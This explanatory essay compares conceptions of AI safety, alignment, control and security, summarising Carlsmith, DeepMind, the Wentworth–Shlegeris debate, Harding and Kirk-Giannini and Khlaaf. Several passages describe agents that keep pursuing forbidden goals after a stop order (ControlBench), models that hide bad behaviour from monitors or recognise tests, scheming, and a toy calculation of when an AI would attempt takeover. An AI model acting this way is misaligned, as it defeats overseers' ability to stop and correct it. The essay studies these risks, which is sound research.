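The developer cares about some measure of behaviour, *y*ₜ, such as how toxic the model's answers are. Perrier assumes that it depends on the weights in a simple way:

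*y*ₜ = *c* · *w*ₜ + *v*ₜ

Here *c* is how much each weight matters and *v*ₜ is more noise. The developer can now calculate which corrections will keep *y*ₜ near its target and how far it is likely to stray, which tests on a handful of examples can't show. But the calculation requires knowing *c*, and nobody knows of such a simple relation between a large language model's weights and its behaviour. Perrier presents the equations only as the simplest possible stand-in, and hopes that methods for uncertain systems can at least give bounds that hold with high probability.

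Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook still goes hungry, and so lacks control in this sense. On this view, control isn't mainly about the AI. People are in control if they can set and revise their goals, can sense what is happening and act on it, have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and rely on helpers whose goals fit well enough with their own. They can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If every supermarket in a town orders its stock through the same faulty AI system, the town may lose control of its food supply even though the system isn't seeking power. The definition captures something people care about, but it is so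 broad that a drought could also cause a loss of control.

### Where alignment fits in

Paul Christiano treats alignment as one approach to the control problem in Bostrom's sense, with boxing as another. In the 2018 postscript to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he saw a tentative consensus in favour of alignment. Chin and colleagues also place alignment inside control, but their reason is that people need helpers with compatible goals, among other things, to get what they want.

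Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out two lines of defence against misalignment, the second of which is often called "AI control". Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals. They look for better ways to judge its work, use those judgements to train it, and work out which situations the training has to cover. In case this fails, they also monitor the model and limit its access, much as a company might guard against an untrusted employee. The two defences can interfere with each other. If developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, which makes the monitor less useful.

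Christiano and Google DeepMind use "control" for different things, so they seem to disagree about which category contains the other. Both accept that some measures change the AI's goals and others limit the harm it can do.

Li and colleagues make the bolder claim that alignment and controllability are separate requirements. They argue that training makes good behaviour more likely, but that people also need authority over a system when its usual behaviour isn't good enough. They tested this with ControlBench, a set of 900 risky tasks for AI agents, split evenly across six categories. Every task includes an objective, a safety or control condition, something the agent must not complete, and a criterion for deciding whether the agent carried on anyway. Language models generated and filtered the candidate tasks, and people chose and edited the final set.

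The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The basic agent failed to yield in 63% of tasks. Publicly available safety tools reduced this to 58%, and a system that automatically selects the agent's skills reduced it to 59%. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction but kept pursuing the forbidden goal by another route.

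These results are good evidence that an agent can ignore a limit it has understood, though the failure rates don't apply to everyday use because the tasks came from prompts designed to get around safeguards. The results are weaker evidence that controllability is separate from alignment. An agent that reads its operator's stop order and carries on is not trying to do what the operator wants, so by Christiano's definition it has failed at intent alignment. Li and colleagues expect this objection and reply that alignment concerns a system's default behaviour. But their experiment mostly tests whether agents comply with instructions, and they haven't built the full control layer they recommend. The case for a separate category is much clearer for a mechanism that cuts off the agent's access, because such a mechanism, unlike a request to stop, doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to comply,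 provided that the agent can't tamper with it.

### Avoiding, handling or solving the problem

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith revised his account of what solving the alignment problem requires. It now starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a scenario in which AI systems seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended and come to dominate the planet, leaving humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. Carlsmith accepts that "control" might be a better name than "safety", but worries that it would make people think only of limits on what an AI can do. An AI might also be safe because of its motivations, or because of both its motivations and those limits.

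Carlsmith counts a failure at Safety as a failure at alignment. If people achieve Safety, he asks whether they built superintelligent agents and whether they can safely get those agents to use their main abilities. He calls the outcome a "victory" if people have both Safety and the Benefits, and a "costly non-failure" if they have only Safety.

| | Victory | Costly non-failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided: nobody built superintelligent agents | Narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds provide the benefits | People go without the benefits, or wait |
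| Handled: the agents exist, but people can't safely use their main abilities | The agents do a few restricted tasks and other tools do the rest | The restricted tasks are all that people get |
| Solved: people can safely use the agents' main abilities | The agents provide the benefits | Impossible by definition |

Suppose a company builds a superintelligent agent without knowing what its goals are. The company keeps the agent in a sealed facility and lets it write only mathematical proofs, which a simple program checks. As long as nothing escapes, the company has handled the problem through control, without making any progress on alignment. This is a victory if other people have narrower systems that can already develop the medicines and power plants people hoped for. If all they have is the theorems, it is a costly non-failure, because the agent is contained but people still lack those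 benefits.

Later, the company's researchers learn how to get the agent to do its best on any task without going rogue, and they ask it to design vaccines. They have now solved the problem, and as in Carlsmith's earlier account, it doesn't matter whether the agent is kind or merely sees no better option.

Suppose a careless rival has already released another AI, which takes over the world a month later. By Carlsmith's definition, the company still solved the alignment problem before humanity lost control. He accepts this odd result because he wants to separate the technical work from the job of stabilising the world. If there is no rival but a dictator owns the company and uses the agent to crush all opposition, the outcome even counts as a victory, because Benefits requires only that some humans could put the AI to good use. He also doesn't count it as a loss of control if people voluntarily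 hand over enough power for AI systems to run civilisation.

These boundaries are sensible for someone who studies rogue AI, but they leave out a lot. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, not whether a rogue system escapes. The dictator's obedient agent is dangerous because it confers such power, and better control would make it more useful to the dictator.

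### The case for a category of its own

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith updates Bostrom's split by distinguishing motivation control from option control. "Option" is a better word than "capability" because rewarding an AI for cooperating changes its options without making it less capable. In this account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one.

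Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and cooperation at 20. It will try to take over if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. Motivation control tries to change how much the AI values these outcomes, for example by making takeover less attractive. Option control tries to lower the chance of success or improve what the AI gets for cooperating. If the chance of success is zero, it makes no difference whether the AI values takeover at 100 or at a million. If the chance is only close to zero, the AI's values still matter. An AI that values takeover at a million would try even with a one in ten thousand chance, though the attempt would almost always fail.

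The main reason to treat control as a category of its own is that restrictions can work without anyone knowing what the AI wants, which is hard to find out. According to the 2026 Singapore agenda, capabilities and behaviour that undermine control are now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Its examples include models that can tell when they are in a test. Such a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, so its good behaviour reveals little about its motives. The proponents of control whom Wentworth quotes add that developers could meet their standard for the first highly useful AIs without any fundamental research breakthroughs.

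Some kinds of option control lack this advantage. Rewarding an AI for cooperating requires some idea of what it would like, which Carlsmith lists among the difficulties. Control measures also need testing, and a model that recognises tests can spoil those too. The Singapore agenda warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

### Whether it works on stronger systems

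Carlsmith thinks the core difficulty with restrictions is that a very advanced AI might find strategies that humans couldn't have thought of or wouldn't recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. Bostrom concluded that a boxed superintelligence would get out "sooner or later".

Advocates of control mostly agree. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one quotes their earlier statement that they expect control alone to be insufficient for "wildly superintelligent" AI. Their methods depend on a fairly small gap in ability between the AI and its overseers, which are people and weaker, trusted AI systems. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents, thinks the methods would probably still reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent systems.

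Control is a way to gain time. The *Superintelligence 13* guide made a similar point, that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without letting anyone use it fully, while a less careful developer builds an unrestrained one. But it also suggested that a restrained AI might help people reach a more stable situation, and Carlsmith builds on that hope. He would use both kinds of control as layers of defence, relying heavily on restrictions for early systems. Those systems' work would then help develop a mature science of AI motivation before anyone builds a full superintelligence.

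### Whether it addresses the right danger

Wentworth thinks this plan will probably fail for reasons unrelated to scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers to work against them. He expects the first AIs that can transform research to be about as capable as humans, with the much more dangerous superintelligence coming later. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so developers will ask the early AIs to find out how.

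Wentworth expects early AI to give developers "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. People can't easily check it, because the obvious test is to build a superintelligence and see what happens. In his scenario, the developers believe they have a solution and go ahead, and everyone dies, even though the early AI never schemed against anybody. A researcher might even have correctly concluded that it wasn't scheming, but that wouldn't make its answers right. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

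Shlegeris called Wentworth's argument a reasonable account of the limitations of control, but a very unconvincing case for giving it less than, say, 20% of all research effort on safety. Stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good to him. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as control. He thinks getting useful research out of an honest AI is worth working on too, but he doesn't call that control, so his definition mostly excludes the slop that worries Wentworth.

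One commenter assumed a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, which gives humanity a 0.9% chance of surviving both. In this example, a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk and raises that chance to 0.95%, while a billion spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98% and raises it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both are well worth the money. They may be, but on these figures alignment spending raises the chance of survival by 18 times as much as control spending, which supports Wentworth's view of the priorities. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 99% risk. If the later risk were also 10% and a billion dollars halved it, both investments would raise the chance of survival equally.

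About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. The Singapore agenda's warning about behaviour that undermines control gives Shlegeris some support, because this behaviour already affects safety testing. The warning doesn't show how hard the problem is to fix, or whether slop is worse.

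Other commenters worried that if control prevents minor disasters, people may never become frightened enough to work on alignment, and a more capable AI could then get past the controls. They also worried that methods for getting useful research out of AI could speed up the race to superintelligence as much as they speed up safety work. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to most plans that don't include a pause in AI development, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

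Control also faces a moral objection. One critic feared "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus" for extracting work from misaligned AI systems. An advocate of control sympathised but thought the actual techniques were troubling only if it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. Carlsmith is more troubled. If AI systems' interests matter morally, he writes, almost everything he discusses raises disturbing questions. That includes methods of changing what an AI wants, so the objection also applies to alignment.

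## Safety as the prevention of harm, and how much harm counts

People who work on AI control want to prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, and someone has to decide which outcomes are that bad. Some writers would count both a biased hiring decision and human extinction as safety problems if AI caused them, while others count only extinction and similar disasters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe three conceptions of AI safety and argue for the broadest.

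### Three conceptions of the field

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. People in the field often define it in similar terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, is about "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design. Wikipedia's definition covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI.

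The Catastrophic Conception limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. Many people who would accept the broad definition still talk this way. The same Wikipedia article adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, opens a series of introductory posts with the worry that humans might build agents much more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with human goals.

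Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify what could go wrong in systems such as aircraft and power plants, estimate how likely it is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Many people think AI researchers could learn from these methods. The Engineering Conception is the stronger claim that work counts as AI safety only if it uses them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see this view in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that safety engineering could unite research on ethics with research on extreme risks.

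The choice of conception affects quite ordinary projects:

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring racial bias in a hiring system | Included | Excluded | Included if it uses engineering methods |
| Detecting inputs unlike the training data | Included | Included only if it would help with future catastrophes | Included |
| Arguing from theory that capable agents will seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
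| Designing a licence for models trained with a lot of computing power | Included | Included if the aim is to prevent catastrophe | Excluded |

### The argument for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini start by asking what a concept of AI safety is for, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They conclude that the concept should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that using it should help reduce the harm AI causes.

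They think the Safety Conception better explains what unites AI safety research. A philosophical paper about power-seeking has little in common with an algorithm that spots unusual inputs, except that both aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude a lot of typical work, because most technical research consists of experiments on existing models and doesn't depend on how bad the harm is. For example, language models produce hate speech for the same reason they produce bomb-making instructions, because their training text contained both. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work. They argue that any other narrow definition would also cut off related work, and that a wider one would add projects with nothing to unite them.

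Some evidence from published research supports this part of the argument. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Even so, 72% of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Interpretability researchers may still be worried about catastrophe, and abstracts often leave out motives, but the methods are mostly general.

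In their argument about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and uses the same basis to choose which experts advise governments. The second does this only for future catastrophes, and the third only for work that uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the two restricted communities will probably prevent less harm, because they will automatically pass over some projects and experts that would have reduced it.

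They add that technical work is easier to do and to check on systems that already exist. If safety means preventing future catastrophe, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that claimed a benefit for future systems would be doing safety research. The teams that make this claim will tend to be those that already accept the Catastrophic Conception. Companies could also talk about safety in the distant future while resisting regulation of what they sell today.

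The practical points are stronger than the thought experiment, which comes close to assuming its conclusion because a community that always picks the best projects will do at least as well with a longer list to pick from. Real funders can't compare a bias audit with a plan for containing superintelligence like this, because nobody knows precisely how much harm to expect from either problem. Restricting the safety field might also do no damage if a separate field with enough money works on what it leaves out, such as bias.

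The argument therefore depends on whether work outside "safety" loses money and attention. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) describes a worrying pattern in which major AI companies reportedly invested heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. This shows what the companies valued, but not that a broader definition of safety would have saved any jobs.

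### Whether the broad concept sets priorities

One objection to the Safety Conception is that it would reduce support for work on catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. If it doesn't, as they suspect, a community that puts it first is making the world less safe.

The reply is sound, but it shows that the Safety Conception does little to settle which research to fund. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept it and still fund completely different research. However, people don't expect a definition of medicine, which covers both acne and plague, to determine which deserves more money.

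The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broad concept of safety and needed a further principle to choose its subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright. After extensive consultation, the team dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope would complement the work of a United Nations panel. The new edition still covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, so the team didn't simply switch to the Catastrophic Conception.

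AI companies make a similar choice when they publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. These frameworks list the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, they mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Most have no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in areas such as housing or employment. The two exceptions Silva and Oduro give are Nvidia's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination "at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. A framework's triggers have more influence on when a company has to act than the definition of safety it prefers.

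### A separate name for existential safety

Some researchers accept that bias and privacy matter but want a separate name for work on extinction, partly because of how the term "AI safety" has changed. Krueger recounts in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the term was broadened around 2015 to win respectability, which also diluted it. He saw the effect when he became a founding research director at the UK's AI safety institute. His counterpart there, Yarin Gal, identified with "AI safety" but not with "AI existential safety", a name that researchers had popularised to resist the dilution.

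*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows how easily the two meanings mix. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it as an example of the broad conception. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents it as the agenda that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's fears about superintelligence into technical problems. Krueger cites it as an example of the effort to gain legitimacy. All three readings may be right, since a broad definition is a sensible way to present a worry that many readers would find absurd.

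An earlier solution was to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that this grouped AI ethics with preventing car crashes, although the fields were almost entirely separate, and implied that extinction was far off. He also thinks the breadth of "AI safety" has been politically damaging. Racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models, which made it easier for the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry to associate the whole subject with "wokeness" and dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction too.

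The better argument for a separate name is that one of the main questions in existential safety is which techniques will keep working as systems become more powerful, and a researcher judged on present harm has little reason to ask it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that a safety technique may work on today's systems and fail on more powerful ones, reducing harm now but giving people a false sense of security later.

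They also quote a list by Jason Matheny of reasons people deal badly with the risk of extinction. People struggle with very large numbers and very small probabilities. Policymakers rarely plan far beyond the current administration, and nobody gets a noticeable personal benefit from making extinction slightly less likely. This is a good reply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want every project to compete on its merits. If people systematically misjudge the merits of one kind of work, it may need a protected budget. But people who struggle with small probabilities can also overestimate them, in which case a protected budget would give that work too much money.

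Critch and Krueger chose extinction as their subject because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. They say that leaving out other issues implies no judgement about their importance, and they see existential safety as overlapping with both ordinary safety and ethics. Fairness and accountability in today's AI systems may have nothing to do with survival, but they could come to affect it if much more powerful systems affect the whole world and nobody governs them well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to a separate discipline under any name, though a named speciality within a larger field seems compatible with most of what they want.

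People who agree to count only catastrophes still have to say how large a catastrophe must be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe, quotes a threshold of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a MIRI researcher follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Taken literally, this definition would count a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone as safe. The reasoning is that anyone who could get the risk from a truly useful AGI below 50% would have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the risk much further. That may be a reasonable research milestone, but it would not be an acceptable definition for a regulator.

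### The quarrel between ethics and safety

The dispute over catastrophe is also about whose suffering counts. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that "once we're all extinct", these other issues cease to matter. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the possibility of AI replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

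Silva and Oduro reply that what seems catastrophic depends on who defines catastrophe. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the well-being of one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as the well-being of humanity. On this view, anti-Blackness is already a catastrophe, because it supplied the justification for slavery and colonialism and still leads societies to accept Black deaths, and AI researchers who classify racial harm as "bias" are deciding that it doesn't threaten the people who matter.

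The survey of conference papers was meant to test this. Of the safety abstracts, 11% mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. None of the safety abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that these results are partly due to the definitions, which assigned most work on social bias to ethics. They therefore also checked each paper's vocabulary, whatever its category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety.

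The most telling cases are papers about safety measures that themselves cause harm. Several found that toxic-language filters or alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics, but safety teams should presumably want to know about them too, because an AI system did the harm and a safety measure caused it.

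Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The survey can't establish this, because it didn't measure severity, and researchers writing about human extinction have no particular reason to name one community. Tegmark is right that extinction would end every other problem, but this doesn't establish how likely extinction is or whether work on surveillance detracts from preventing it.

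Lazar and Nelson argue that the technical agenda can't deal with the dangers of advanced AI, present or future, without a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions that build and use it. Even someone who cares only about catastrophe should consider this criticism.

### What the prevention of harm leaves out

Even the Safety Conception doesn't cover all the ethical questions about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point this out themselves, to show that their definition isn't so broad as to be trivial. They give these examples:

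- **Legitimacy.** Some questions are about who may exercise power through AI. If a city lets a private company's system allocate public housing, residents can object that nobody gave the company this authority, even if no family is worse off.
- **Justice for people already harmed.** Holding a company accountable may prevent future harm, but its main purpose is to do right by the victims. Similarly, a bank that explains to a rejected borrower how to challenge the decision may owe them that explanation whether or not it improves the system.
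- **Human flourishing.** Someone who uses AI to invent better forms of political representation is trying to build something good, which is different from preventing something bad.

They also exclude much of the work that questions whether a supposed harm is really harmful or can be measured, because safety research, as they describe it, assumes both. This exclusion matters for fairness, since some critics doubt that a number can capture fairness at all. If the ethics and safety fields merged under the Safety Conception, a good part of ethics would still be left out.

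*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, written by a MIRI researcher, makes a similar complaint from a very different starting point. It argues that the goal is to use AI to bring about an excellent long-term future without killing everyone in the process, and that safety is only a proxy for this, because an AGI that does nothing useful is perfectly safe. The researcher would rather stop using the word "safety" than let people forget that it differs from the goal.

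### Doing what was intended

Safety engineers have a different objection, which concerns how AI researchers connect safety with alignment. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes a system requirement from a safety property. A requirement turns what stakeholders want into something the system should do. Safety means that the system doesn't harm people, the environment or property around it, whatever anyone wanted it to do. Khlaaf classes value alignment as a kind of requirement, because people's intentions and needs are expressions of their values. Alignment is therefore not part of safety, and developers who equate the two have been able to neglect safety.

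Khlaaf illustrates the distinction with a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn. The system requirement is to get into the right lane in time. The safety requirement is not to cross into a lane if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Some invented numbers show how a car can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and moves into the next lane 20 metres ahead of a van, which is doing a legal 30 metres per second. The van must lose the difference in speed, *v*, before it uses up the gap, *d*. If it brakes steadily, the deceleration it needs is

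*a* = *v*² / 2*d* = 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared

The lane change is unsafe by Khlaaf's standard even if the van's driver reacts instantly. If the driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the necessary deceleration doubles to 5 metres per second squared. The car should have waited for a gap of at least 35 metres. But nothing in the car malfunctioned, and it got into the correct lane in time for the turn, as its designers and passenger intended.

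One could reply that the designers surely also intended not to endanger vans, so the car wasn't fully aligned with their wishes. Khlaaf answers that even well-meant specifications have unexplored consequences, especially in complex systems. Somebody therefore has to look for hazards separately.

The argument works well against inferring safety from intent alignment, but less well against inferring it from outcome alignment, which already includes what happens to the van. The argument also concerns a property of a system, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research. Alignment research can belong to the field of AI safety because it aims to reduce harm, even if every aligned system still needs its own safety assessment.

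That assessment is hard to carry out for today's general-purpose models. Safety engineers usually begin with the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. A chatbot that people use for homework, legal advice and medical questions has no such limits. Khlaaf compares the problem to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended use separately, which is a lot of work for a product with millions of uses.

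### Whether harm has to be physical

Suppose a video app's algorithm chooses clips to keep people watching, and some users become anxious and isolated as a result. The algorithm does what the company intended, but whether it is unsafe depends on what counts as harm. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes. That definition seems to cover the anxiety at first, but it is less clear whether it still does once the company knows about the anxiety and leaves the algorithm alone.

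*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses social media algorithms as an example of how the idea of harm has widened. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. Bullying, for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It later included new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse between adults, and milder ones, such as a single unintentional act.

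Fearnley and Habli start from the usual definition of safety in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm in this sense has always included severe psychological injury, such as trauma, and engineers also worry about cluttered cockpit displays that overload a pilot's mind. More recently, people have added milder psychological harms, such as anxiety caused by a video app, and new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and damage to democracy.

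The engineers also class existential risk as a new kind of harm, which is awkward for people who complain that ethics has diluted AI safety, because by that standard both concerns are new. But the classification is only partly convincing, because killing everyone is plainly harm to human health. The newer elements are the speculation about future systems and the concern for human autonomy and humanity's ability to create value.

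Critics of broadening the definition of safety think it makes the word useless. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and deal with layoffs. Both have a point that institutions can be overloaded. But an agency's job is usually narrower than the concept it is named after, and a government can assign discrimination to another agency without denying that it is harmful.

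Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) calls for a concept of safety that is "both expansive and specific", covering harms from social bias to physical accidents while using existing specialist methods for controlling physical and psychological harm. Khlaaf's risk assessment similarly lists biased output from a language model as a hazard and rates its severity as critical.

Habli's definition also depends on the word "unacceptable". Harm can rarely be avoided completely, and a surgeon cuts a patient on purpose because the expected benefit justifies it. No calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable, so Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help decide.

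Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good overall. They worry that if everything is a safety issue, the concept of safety will be meaningless in practice, and that developers may pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety. But they also see an advantage for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "harm" could mean many things, the developer has to specify which harms the argument covers. A company writing a safety case for its video app would have to say whether it counts users' anxiety as a harm, how much of it is acceptable, and to whom.

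## Security as defence against an adversary

A safety case for a video app may show that ordinary use seldom harms anyone, but it gives little assurance about what happens if somebody breaks in and changes what the app recommends. Other industries have long treated accidents and attacks separately. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of aviation, where equipment standards and operating procedures prevent accidents, while passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors are meant to stop hijackers. The AI field usually makes a similar distinction between safety, which deals with unintended failure, and security, which deals with deliberate attack.

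### Alice, Bob and Eve in numbers

Lin and colleagues illustrate the division with Alice's message to Bob, and a toy version shows why noise and an adversary call for different defences. Suppose Alice sends the number 41 with a checksum of 5, the last digit of the sum of the number's digits. If noise turns 41 into 47, Bob adds the digits, gets 11 and expects a checksum of 1. He sees a 5, so he asks Alice to repeat the message. But if Eve wants Bob to read 91, she can work out the matching checksum and send 91 with a 0. Bob accepts her message because the checksum is correct.

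Alice and Bob can stop Eve with a secret. They agree in advance on two numbers from 0 to 100, say 17 and 5. Alice multiplies her message by 17, adds 5, and uses the remainder after dividing by 101 as her code:

17 × 41 + 5 = 702 = 6 × 101 + **96**

Alice sends 41 with the code 96. The right code for 91 would be 37, but Eve can't work that out. The message and code she has seen fit 101 different pairs of secret numbers, and each pair gives a different code for 91, so she has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly. If Alice and Bob replace 101 with a 40-digit prime number and use new secrets for every message, Eve has practically no chance.

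### What goes on each side

Lin and colleagues sort the problems of real AI systems in the same way:

| System | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI | It misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image | An attacker tampers with the training data to skew diagnoses |
| Self-driving car | It fails to see properly in a sudden downpour | A hacker sends it false GPS signals |
| Chatbot | It invents medical facts | An attacker uses prompt injection, planting instructions in text the model reads, to get past its filters |

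They also count misaligned objectives, power-seeking and the risk of human extinction as safety problems. In their view, a security problem requires something of value, a weakness, and an adversary who intends to exploit it. Security then means preserving three properties under attack: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system or its data) and availability (the system works when people need it).

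This splits misuse in two. Lin and colleagues call it misuse in the safety sense when a patient relies on a chatbot's false medical advice, and misuse in the security sense when an attacker tricks the chatbot into writing malicious code. But if a model has no safeguards, someone can get malicious code just by asking for it. Defining security as resilience to attacks on the system leaves out this case, even though the person's intent is hostile.

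Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, so that safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings and security means keeping the surroundings from harming the system. This often gives the same answer as asking whether there is an adversary, but the two tests can differ. A flood that destroys a data centre is a security failure by Khlaaf's definition, even though there is no adversary. When a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards and obtains instructions for a bomb, there is an adversary, but Khlaaf's definition makes it a safety failure because the people in danger are outside the system.

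Qi and colleagues would say that the bomb case is a security failure when the safeguard breaks, and also a safety failure if somebody gets hurt. They use this distinction to answer critics who think such attacks don't matter because chatbots' instructions are too naive to work. Even if the instructions don't work, the safeguard has failed, and the same weakness will be more dangerous in a more capable model. This is a good reason to study safeguards before the harm is serious, though it doesn't show that today's failures do much damage.

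Some rules serve both safety and security. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company whose AI agent needs approval for refunds above $50. Either an honest mistake or a fraudster could lead the agent to break this rule. The paper therefore treats the choice of label as depending on which source of risk one has in mind, and doesn't use the label to decide which rules to study. That seems sensible for a company that just wants the rule to hold, but the label matters more when the company has to decide how to test the rule.

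### Frequencies and worst cases

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, separates attacks from failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. They differ mainly in how they use probability. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that occurs by accident one time in a million may occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

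Suppose a bank's AI assistant has such a fault, and one random input in a million makes it reveal another customer's data. A customer who sends 20 random inputs a day for ten years sends about 73,000 in all. The chance of ever triggering the fault is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^73,000 ≈ 7%

An attacker writes a program that tries 1,000 random inputs a second. In 50 minutes it has tried three million, and the chance that at least one has worked is

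1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%

Once the attacker finds an input that causes the fault, they can reuse it repeatedly or sell it. If the bank fixes half of these inputs, it halves the risk to ordinary customers but only lengthens the attacker's search from 50 minutes to 100.

Rarity does protect the bank if it makes the search long enough. A good password, for example, is safe because nobody has time to try all the possibilities. If the bank limited each account to 100 inputs a day, the same three million attempts from a single account would take 82 years. Assuming the worst case therefore means asking what an attacker with a certain amount of time, money and access could find, rather than assuming an attacker who can do anything. Attackers also don't have to search at random, since some methods use a model's internal calculations to find inputs that will make it fail.

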